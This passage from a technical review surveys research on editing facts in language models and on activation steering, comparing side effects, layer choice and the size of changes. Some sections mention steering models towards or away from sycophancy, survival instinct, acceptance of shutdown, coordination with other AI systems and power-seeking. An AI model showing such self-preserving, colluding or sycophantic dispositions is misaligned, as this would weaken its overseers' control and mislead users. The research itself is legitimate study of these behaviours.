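This does not show that the targeted edit was the smallest possible. Shih and colleagues did not calculate the shortest change that would produce the desired bit, and in the network for "p and q" that change was shorter than the targeted one. They also chose the Function Vector's strength for its effectiveness, so a weaker version might have compared better on size.

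The experiments provide good evidence that a model can work out the consequences of an edited value, which is the first half of the argument for causal targeting. They do not test the second half, which concerns side effects. Shih and colleagues did not measure whether the edit changed the model's fluency, factual knowledge or behaviour on other tasks. They checked ordinary behaviour only when blocking attention connections, not when editing the value.

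The setting was also favourable, because the researchers knew the rule for every state and had trained the model to write the relevant value at a known position. A fact or a tendency to refuse requests may have no single value of this kind. The word tasks were closer to ordinary use, but each model was tested on only one task and at one layer, which Shih and colleagues had chosen because steering worked well there.

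In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) check directly for unwanted changes. They look for a compact representation that several later operations can use, such as comparing two relations or updating a variable in a program. They copy it from one run to another and measure whether the intended change happens and whether other specified items keep their values. On an overall score that included both measures, a representation shared by all the operations did better than separate ones for each operation. Blocking the routes that use the shared representation removed about 75% of the intended effect, compared with 15% for similar control routes. The items meant to stay unchanged all came from the same structured tasks, so this check does not cover the model's unrelated abilities either.

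## Does knowing where a fact is processed make for a cleaner edit?

ROME and MEMIT edit layers that a causal test has linked to recalling facts. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found that edits don't succeed more often, or do less damage, at the layers where the test locates the particular fact being edited. Another way of choosing layers has given better results, but the improvement is much clearer in how well an edit carries over to new question formats than in how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

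### How causal tracing works

The test is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used to choose ROME's layer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which hides the building's name from the model.
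3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts one stored activation back in its place, and the model computes the rest as usual.

If the stored activation brings back the answer "Seattle", it carries information about the fact. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where that information is. In one example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. The tracing effect is the share of this loss that the stored activation recovers:

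(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

An activation that raised the probability to 0.5 would have an effect of about 0.54. A single MLP layer adds little, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. With a window of five layers, an effect at layer 6 could come from any of layers 4 to 8.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over many facts and found that, for MLP layers, they were largest at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers. ROME therefore edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 individual facts in GPT-J, the effects for many peaked outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT can still change facts by editing the usual layers, which suggests that an edit does not have to be made where the fact is.

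### Tracing effects and edit success

To test this, Hase and colleagues edited each of the 652 CounterFact facts at layer 6 and at eight other layers, ranging from the first to the last of GPT-J's 28. GPT-J completed all the facts correctly before editing, so there was knowledge to locate. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875.

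ROME generally did not work better on facts with a larger tracing effect at the edited layer, as it would if tracing were a good guide. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. In a linear regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

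Part of the reason is that there was little left to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. Other methods and goals gave tracing more of a chance. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and they tried five goals, illustrated here with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

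- insertion, which makes the model answer "Sweden";
- reversal, which makes it give the answer from the corrupted run;
- erasure, which makes "Spain" less probable;
- amplification, which makes "Spain" more probable;
- forcing, which makes it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject.

The table shows the percentage of variation in success that the regressions explained, with and without the tracing effect. The fine-tuning results are for one layer.

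| Goal | Fine-tuning, layer only | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing | ROME, layer only | ROME, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 75.6 | 75.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Reversal | 6.7 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Erasure | 64.3 | 64.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Amplification | 38.3 | 39.3 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Forcing | 69.7 | 72.4 | 42.2 | 42.5 |

Across all goals and methods, the largest gain from tracing was 3.2 percentage points, when forcing was done by fine-tuning five layers. Forcing has little practical use, but it most closely resembles causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input. Even for forcing, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer worked better.

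When Hase and colleagues looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 points for ROME. This suggests that tracing's failure isn't explained by most facts being spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. Tracing also failed for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and in a different test that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

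Tracing still has some use despite these results. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it doesn't identify the best layer to edit for a given fact.

### Damage to other facts

The same experiments measured side effects, which matter more for whether targeting makes an edit cleaner. After an edit to Paris, for example, the new answer should not become more probable for Marseille. The researchers scored how little its probability changed for such neighbours. For insertion, the choice of layer explained at most 1.4% of the variation in this score, and tracing added at most another half a point. Damage to neighbours therefore varied far more from fact to fact than from layer to layer. (The score tracks only the new answer, so it would miss a switch from the correct answer to some third one.)

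The choice of layer had a larger effect on what the model wrote about the edited subject itself. Hase and colleagues sampled the unedited model's continuations of phrases such as "Paris is a", then measured how much less probable each edit made them. Edits to later layers generally reduced these probabilities less, whereas edits to earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores. The best layer therefore depends partly on which side effects a developer most wants to avoid, so knowing where the fact is stored is not enough to choose it.

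### Editing a layer that does not hold the fact

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to work out how this could happen.

They first tested activation patching on 40 pairs of CounterFact facts that the model recalled correctly. The two facts in each pair shared a relation, such as the locations of two landmarks. They used DAS to find a single direction in an MLP layer's hidden activations where patching from one subject to the other would change the answer. These patches often worked, but replacing the layer's entire hidden activation, which copies all of the layer's information about the other subject, had almost no effect. The patches also stopped working when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output matrix W maps to zero. As in the network with three hidden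 units, the patch combined a disconnected direction, which differs between the two subjects, with a dormant one, which can change the output.

A rank-one weight edit such as ROME's can do the same thing. It adds a matrix abᵀ to the layer's weight matrix W, so an activation h produces an extra output of (bᵀh)a. The vector b determines which activations trigger the change, and a determines what the layer adds. This can work even if the layer contributed nothing to the fact before the edit.

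A layer with two hidden units illustrates this. Suppose that its activations are (x, 0) and its output weights are (0, 2). The output is always 0, so causal tracing would find nothing here. Changing the weights to (1, 2) makes the output x. An intervention on the activations can produce the same output without changing the weights:

h′ = h − (vᵀh)v, with v = (−1, 0.5).

This turns (x, 0) into (0, x/2), which clears the disconnected unit and switches on the dormant one. Without the disconnected part, v is (0, 0.5), so vᵀh is 0 and nothing changes.

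Makelov and colleagues tested whether real ROME edits have a counterpart of this kind. For each edit, they calculated the v whose intervention best matched it over typical activations. The solution has the form

v = αW⁺a + u, with Wu = 0,

where α is a constant and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The first term makes the layer's output move in the direction a. The second term is disconnected, so it can be adjusted to make the intervention respond to the same activations as the edit without changing the direction of the output.

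In layers 20 to 35, the interventions closely matched the ROME edits in how much they raised the new answer's probability and disturbed the layer's output overall. Without the disconnected term, every success score fell below 0.001. Conversely, the researchers proved that for any such patch along a single direction, some rank-one edit gives the same layer output at the patched token. In their experiments, the permanent edit changed the model's answers about as often as the temporary patch.

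This explains how ROME can succeed at a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, and why its success is poor evidence that the fact was there. But Makelov and colleagues do not conclude that such edits are bad. A patch that uses a dormant pathway gives a misleading picture of how the model works, whereas the purpose of an edit is to change the model. They did not test whether these edits damage other facts or produce the implied changes. The implied changes might not appear, because the layers that supplied the old answer may still supply it when a question takes a different form.

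### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem lies with causal tracing, not targeting in general. On their account, early MLP layers begin recall by looking up the subject's attributes and adding them to the residual stream, and later components extract the requested one. A test that measures only the final answer may pick out the extraction components. Editing those would leave the old attribute in the stream, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it.

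The researchers compared the two targets in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset listed whether each of 1,567 athletes played basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer, and chose the MLP layers over which accuracy rose sharply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. A probe shows only that information is present, but the researchers also based their choice on an earlier analysis of how a different model recalls these facts.

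The CounterFact experiments used path patching, a causal method that changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. They first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP layers with the largest effect through those components.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components so that the model would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup, causal tracing and random selections all had the same number of trainable parameters. With questions in the training format, all the edits worked about equally well. With multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than editing any other selection.

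To test whether the old facts were gone, they also retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport does not reveal another's, so if an edit had removed the facts, the retrained model should have recovered few of the remaining sports. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten sports after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, fine-tuning the whole model, all the MLP layers or random components worked nearly as well as targeting the lookup layers. This test is therefore better evidence that causal tracing led to a poor choice of components than that the lookup layers were the best choice.

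The advantage almost disappeared when the edit reassigned every player of one sport to golf. The selections scored about the same, with the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Retraining was uninformative here because a model that relearns that some basketball players play basketball can reasonably generalize to the rest.

### More thorough, but not much cleaner

In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues made the models forget the sport of every basketball player without teaching them a new one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Lower is better in the first two results columns, and higher is better in the last two.

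| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original format | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Targeting the lookup layers lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten facts by 74 points more than targeting the components from causal tracing. Side effects, measured by scores on other athletes and on MMLU, were almost identical. Targeting the lookup layers also did better than training the whole model on every measure except forgetting in the original format, but only by 1 point on other athletes and 1.8 on MMLU. The random selection is a weak comparison because it caused hardly any forgetting. The researchers reused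 the training settings for causal tracing instead of tuning them separately for the random selection.

The CounterFact results were similar. Edits to the lookup layers generalised best to multiple-choice questions, while the other selections changed neighbouring facts only slightly more often. In a separate test, the researchers switched off selected weights instead of fine-tuning them, to control exactly how many changed. They found no significant differences on rewordings or neighbours.

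The evidence also only partly supports the explanation for causal tracing's poor results. For 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected 30% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 36% of those in the lookup layers. Switching off about 6 million weights within that selection changed 0.15% of the extraction MLPs' weights and 0.13% of the lookup layers'. The contrast is much clearer for attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching, which selected 60% of the extraction MLPs' parameters and 9% of the lookup layers'.

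All the edits in the main comparison used fine-tuning, with an objective that also penalised errors on the remaining facts and on ordinary text. This penalty may be why the side effects were so similar. The study did not try minimal-norm updates, so we can't tell whether choosing the lookup layers would make ROME or MEMIT edits cleaner, or whether a small update elsewhere would do as well.

### Tests on newer models

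Most of the 2023 evidence came from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now old and small. Studies of newer models generally find that causal tracing locates a useful region but not necessarily the best layer.

*Moir* (2026) applied causal tracing to three model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, recall was concentrated in layers 2 to 8 and peaked at layer 4, both before and after instruction tuning. This is almost exactly the range Guo and colleagues identified as the lookup layers for athletes in Llama-3-8B. The models and prompts differed, but the match suggests that causal tracing can find lookup layers in some settings, and that it may have failed in the earlier study partly because of how the researchers applied it.

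Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two models of similar size that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four showed the familiar pattern of recall in the early to middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Park and Jo then used MEMIT to insert 500 facts at various places in the two masked models. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and much worse at tokens after the subject, as tracing would suggest. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose each model's editing layers by testing.

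Datta, Liu and Chhabra (*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, 2026) measured how much a poor choice of layer can harm an edit. They used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three models. For most datasets, using a single well-chosen layer worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The exception was WikiBio, for which the table shows efficacy in per cent.

| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma-3-12B |
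|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Layer from causal tracing | 68.9 | 68.2 |

The single layer has an unfair advantage here, because Datta and colleagues chose it using the test facts. They report that layers chosen on separate data also worked well on new facts. They propose their own way of finding the layer, so they have an interest in showing that causal tracing does badly. These scores measure only whether the edit worked, not its side effects.

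A little evidence on side effects comes from models that handle more than text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layer choices in Gemma 3, using a trained network to calculate the weight changes. Specificity was 96.8% with layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.4% with the last three layers. On a finer-grained test of specificity, the last three layers did better, scoring 19.8% compared with 17.4% for the traced layers.

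*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result in models that accept speech, where locations with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. Part of this result concerns the choice of word, since tracing identified the same layers for the first and last words of a spoken subject, but edits based on the first word worked better. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues, who questioned tracing as a guide to the layer but accepted that it had helped to identify the right token.

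### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

Knowing where a fact is processed may be more useful for predicting side effects than for avoiding them. An edit can disturb facts with no obvious connection to it, such as a fact about music after an edit about politics. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predict these effects from the unedited model. For each fact, they take the residual-stream vector at the subject's last token, in the last layer that tracing identifies, and they calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors for two facts. The more similar the vectors, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other.

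The tests used five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. The rank correlation between the similarity score and how much the edit changed the model's output on each fact was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An older method, which compares the gradients for the two facts, had correlations between 0.31 and 0.69. The similarity score's success is consistent with ROME's formula, in which an edit disturbs another fact more when their keys overlap.

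These correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen facts. Baser and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs per model to cover a wide range of disturbance sizes, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. A large disturbance also may not produce a wrong answer. Still, a developer could use the score to decide which facts to check or protect before making an edit.

### Facts that should change and facts that should not

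Huang and colleagues measured how well current methods handle both positive and negative ripples. They made single edits to GPT-J, using facts from RippleEdits, then tested the implied and protected facts they had compiled for each one. The table gives the results in per cent. PMET is a relative of MEMIT, and GLAME uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits.

| Method | Implied facts that the edited model got right | Protected facts that went from right to wrong |
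|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 |

On average, the edited model got more than a third of the implied facts wrong, and nearly two thirds of the protected facts went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit did the most damage. These results are much worse than CounterFact's specificity scores, which mostly measure accuracy on other subjects. The protected facts include other facts about the edited subject, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit to his team.

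Editing at the subject's last token, the location identified by causal tracing, may partly explain why edits also change other facts about the subject. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at that token can't depend on the words that follow. "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi was born in" therefore produce the same key there, and an edit to the first prompt changes the value for the second by the same amount. Minimising the disturbance to other keys can't protect Messi's birthplace, because it shares a key with his team. The edit would need a new value that changes only his team.

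Huang and colleagues also found that protected facts broke more often when their keys were close to the edited key or to one another. Implied facts were updated correctly most often when keys were moderately close, and sometimes less often when keys were very close, possibly because facts with nearly the same key may need different new values. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the closeness of the keys experimentally.

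Huang and colleagues' method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, jointly plans the new values for an edit and the facts it implies. It penalises large changes where an edited key overlaps with a protected one, then applies an update like AlphaEdit's. On Llama-3-8B, its two RippleEdits scores for preserving facts were 66.5% and 57.2%, against 55.7% and 41.4% for AlphaEdit, which received the same lists of related facts. Its three scores for implied changes were 5 to 9 points higher than AlphaEdit's. These figures exclude a further step that rejects risky edits. The method improved both kinds of ripple by choosing better values, without a new test for where the facts are. But it needs a list of the facts to change and protect, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving more of the implied facts off the list would better test whether the improvement extends beyond it.

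## Does a smaller steering change have fewer side effects?

Developers can apply the same steering vector at any strength, so the effect of size is easier to test in steering than in weight editing. The idea that smaller changes are safer combines two claims. The first is that adding more of the same vector does more harm. The second is that, when two different vectors produce the same behaviour, the shorter one does less harm. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim, which is the only one a developer needs when setting the strength of a vector they have already chosen. The case for minimal-norm methods also depends on the second claim, because those methods use size to choose between directions.

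### Measuring relative size

The coefficient α in the steering formula is a poor measure of size, because the same value can mean a large change in one model and a small one in another. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, therefore measures the relative size of a change,

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖,

where h is the activation before steering and h′ the activation after it. Srivastav steered seven models from one language to another by adding αΔd to the residual stream. Here d is a direction of length 1 that separates the two languages, and Δ is the average distance between them along d at that layer. The relative size is then αΔ/‖h‖.

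Both Δ and ‖h‖ vary between layers and models. If the languages are 5 units apart in a layer where activations have length 50, α = 2 gives a relative size of 0.2. If they are 30 units apart in a layer where activations have length 100, the same α gives 0.6.

Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and steering direction at every layer. In all of them, strong steering in late layers made the text repetitive or otherwise degenerate. The problem typically began at layers about three quarters of the way through the model. Late layers may be more fragile, but in at least one model, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, strong steering also produced larger relative changes there. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the size of the change.

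### More of the same vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out how harm grows with strength in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For each possible next token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering along the difference of means multiplies the probability of z by exp(αM(z)), and the model then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. For small α, the average loss on ordinary text rises by about

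½ α² Var(M),

where Var(M) is the variance of M(z) under the model's original predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the original predictions were already the best possible. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the harm.

Suppose two next tokens are equally likely and have M = 1 and M = −1, so the variance is 1. The loss rises by 0.020 at α = 0.2 and by 0.078 at α = 0.4, close to the formula's 0.02 and 0.08. At α = 4 it rises by 3.3, while the formula gives 8.

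Length enters the formula only through M. A vector that changed every token's log-probability by the same amount would do no harm at any length, because the rescaling would cancel the change. The variance, which FishBack's measure also uses at the last layer, can differ greatly between two vectors of equal length.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered 11 real models and measured their loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss rose as the steering strength α moved away from 0 in either direction, roughly quadratically near 0. At large strengths the loss levelled off, because real models normalise the residual stream before computing their output. A large enough steering vector therefore outweighs the prompt's contribution, and the predictions stop depending on the prompt.

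Their conclusion that steering always reduces performance applies to text like the training data, where no change can improve an ideal model. Steering may still help with a particular task. They suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that best brings out the concept while keeping added loss within a fixed limit.

Steering too strongly can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Srivastav gave Qwen3.5-2B 200 multiple-choice science questions while steering it from English to Chinese. Accuracy was 92.0% without steering, 80.5% with moderate steering, and zero with strong steering, because no response had a valid final answer. Invalid answers also caused most of the loss under moderate steering, where accuracy was 92.5% among the 174 responses with a valid answer.

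Removing the harmful part of a steering vector can reduce the side effects of stronger steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines steering of attention queries, the vectors that help determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. In Llama-3.1-8B, stronger steering drew attention away from important tokens. For example, when a model was steered towards power-seeking, its answer wrongly stated that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza. Projecting the steering vector to reduce this shift in attention slightly lowered the maximum steering effect, but largely preserved the model's other abilities at every strength tested.

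### Steering within a limit on lost ability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looks for the strongest useful steering that keeps the loss of other abilities below a set limit. The study covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviours are sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The procedure has five steps:

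1. Build a steering vector at each layer from pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite, and rescale the vectors at each layer to a common length.
2. Use separate questions to choose the layer where steering has the largest combined effect in both directions.
3. At that layer, test strengths from −2 to 2. Reject a strength if it might reduce accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, depending on the budget.
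4. Choose the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if no strength qualifies.
5. Fix these choices and test them on new questions.

The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). The test in step 3 uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy, so an uncertain result counts against steering.

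The procedure made 168 choices, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours, two steering directions and three budgets. These gave 109 distinct interventions, because the procedure sometimes chose no steering, or the same strength for more than one budget. On new questions, the interventions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, almost the same as the 0.125 measured when Raj chose them.

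Limits on lost ability held up less well. Under the 1-point budget, the procedure allowed some steering in 24 of 56 cases, and 9 of those both kept their effect and stayed within the budget on new questions. Under the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 did, and under the 5-point budget, 43 of 56. Raj cautions that the strictest result may partly reflect statistical uncertainty. On a benchmark of 1,500 questions, if steering corrects 2% of the answers and makes another 2% wrong, overall accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change still extends to about one point below zero.

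The effects also varied when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 4. Steering moved the sycophancy score from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77, as intended. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

### What the controls rule out

Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with three kinds of control directions, using 20 of each kind. The last column of the table shows how often the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

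| Direction | Mean gain in the intended behaviour | Real vector above the 97.5th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real steering vector | 0.124 | – |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96 |
| Same examples, shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72 |
| Random, same disruption of unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84 |

The random vectors of the same length test whether any change of that size would produce the behaviour. The shuffled vectors come from the same pairs of answers, but the labels for the behaviour and its opposite are assigned at random within each pair. They test whether the examples or the extraction method would produce the effect without the correct labels.

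The third control tests whether the real vector works by disrupting the model more than a random vector of equal length does. Raj rescaled random directions until their average KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the real vector's. This worked for 94.7% of attempted controls. Even when the real and random vectors disrupted responses to unrelated prompts about equally, the real vectors changed the target behaviour much more.

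The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so their effects tend to cancel in an average even if each is large. The comparison with the 97.5th percentile avoids this problem. Shuffled labels are the hardest control to beat in that comparison, probably because a shuffled vector keeps some of the real direction, with a random sign, and rescaling the vector to full length amplifies that component.

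These comparisons measure only the target behaviour. They show that a vector's length does not explain why steering works, but they do not show whether two vectors of equal length have equally large side effects.

### Comparing the damage from different vectors

Another of Raj's tests measured the size of the steering chosen under the 3-point budget as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Larger relative changes went with larger increases in loss on Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.56 within Llama 2, 0.72 within Mistral and 0.91 within Llama 3.1. Each of these figures combines vectors for seven behaviours, so size helps predict general damage across different vectors, at least when researchers build them in the same way.

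The size of the steering change was less closely correlated with losses in mathematics, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in each of the same three models. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the budget had limited losses on the other benchmarks to 3 points. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on 64 maths questions, and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear fall.

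Ong and colleagues provide evidence that the safe size of a steering change varies widely between vectors. They increased each vector's strength as far as possible without making the text degenerate, which they defined as a rise in perplexity of more than 20% or too much repetition. All the vectors had the same length before scaling and acted at the same layer within each model. The highest acceptable strengths ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, a more than sevenfold difference, from 0.02 to 0.1 in Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this spread may be chance, because a single bad sample could lower a vector's limit.

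A long vector can also have very little effect. In a small control, Ong and colleagues applied random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength, which changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on their four-point scale, compared with a median significant side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 for a real steering vector. But Srivastav found that in some larger Qwen models, random vectors as long as the language vector also pushed the output noticeably towards English.

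A steering vector's direction also affects what a change of a given size achieves. Srivastav compared two ways of finding a language direction in Qwen3.5-2B at matched relative sizes: the difference of means and the principal component that best separated the languages. Steering from English to Chinese succeeded 24.5% of the time with the principal component and 11.2% with the difference of means. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%.

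Preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B compared contrastive, SAE and random directions while keeping the activation's length fixed. Contrastive directions, such as the average difference between English and Mandarin prompts, changed late-layer activations and output probabilities after quite small rotations. SAE directions mostly needed much larger rotations and behaved much like random ones. Changes of the same size can therefore have very unequal effects on the rest of the model. The experiments do not establish which kind of direction has more side effects for a given amount of steering, because they measured the total response, including any intended change. Function Vectors had almost no effect at the natural size of the activation change, so a vector may also have to be very long to be effective.

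Side effects also depend on the layer steered. Raj steered each behaviour at a relative size of 0.20 and measured the other six. Steering two fifths of the way through the model changed the other behaviours by about 0.036 on average, compared with between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths tested. Together, these results show that relative size roughly predicts general damage across vectors but poorly predicts how much any particular behaviour will change.

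### Forecasting side effects before steering

The model's ordinary activations may help predict which behaviours will change, even if the size of the steering change cannot. Ong and colleagues tried to forecast the magnitude of each side effect and its sign, meaning whether steering strengthens or weakens the other behaviour.

The size of a side effect depended mainly on the behaviour being measured, which explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variation in the three models. The steered behaviour explained only 8%, 15% and 5%. Some behaviours therefore seem to change easily whatever the developer steers. But the comparison uses each vector's full range of acceptable strengths, which partly removes differences in how disruptive the vectors are at equal size. The steered behaviour might matter more if the vectors were compared at equal size.

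Whether steering towards one behaviour increased or decreased another depended on the pair. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

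The forecasting method therefore uses a steering vector v for the behaviour that the developer changes, but a linear probe r for the behaviour that may change as a result. A matrix W, learned from ordinary activations, estimates how a change at the steering layer will appear at the later layer where the probe is applied. The predicted side effect is the dot product of Wv and r.

Steering one behaviour can weaken a second even when steering the second strengthens the first. For example, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, behaviour A has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, 0), and behaviour B has steering vector (0.6, 0.8) and probe (−0.5, 1). Steering each behaviour raises its own probe score, but steering A changes B's score by −0.5, while steering B changes A's score by 0.6. The cosine similarity of the steering vectors is 0.6 in both directions, so relying on it would lead to the wrong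 prediction that steering A strengthens B.

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The method needed at most about 2,000 ordinary texts per model, compared with about 128,000 steered texts to measure the side effects directly.

The method's forecasts of the full pattern of side effects were less accurate. For behaviours that it had not seen steered, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, while the estimated reliability of the measurements would have allowed 0.83 to 0.91. Using each behaviour's average sensitivity worked better for finding the largest side effects, but this requires earlier steering experiments. The method is most useful for deciding which behaviours to check before steering.

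### Changes of angle and changes of length

Relative size also combines two geometrically different changes. Adding a vector turns the activation towards the steering direction and usually changes its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two by writing the steered activation as

h′ = β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) u),

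where s is the steering direction and u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to s. Both have length 1. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between h′ and s, and β is the new length divided by the old one.

The first experiment tested whether seven models represent truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the direction of their activations or in the length. Probes on activations rescaled to length 1 were almost as accurate as probes on the original activations, while the accuracy of probes that used only the length was close to chance. The models therefore represent these concepts mainly in the direction.

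This seems to support rotating activations without changing their length, but doing so was harmful when the rotation was large. The table gives five ways to reach γ = 0.7, calculated for an activation that starts perpendicular to s.

| Change | Relative size of the change | New length / old length |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest change that reaches the angle | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Rotate and shorten by 10% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
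| Rotate only | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Rotate and lengthen by 20% | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Add a multiple of s | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested all of these except the shortest. At γ = 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with rotation alone. This length gave the lowest perplexity of those they tried in every repetition. Scores for the target behaviour varied by no more than about 2.5 points. Adding a multiple of s, chosen for each token to reach the same angle, also preserved fluency and MMLU accuracy much better than rotation alone.

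In these tests, larger changes that reached the same angle did less harm. A minimal-norm method that specified only the angle would give the first row, which shortens the activation by 29%, although lengthening it did less harm. The advantage of lengthening was substantial only for strong steering, and every test used a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

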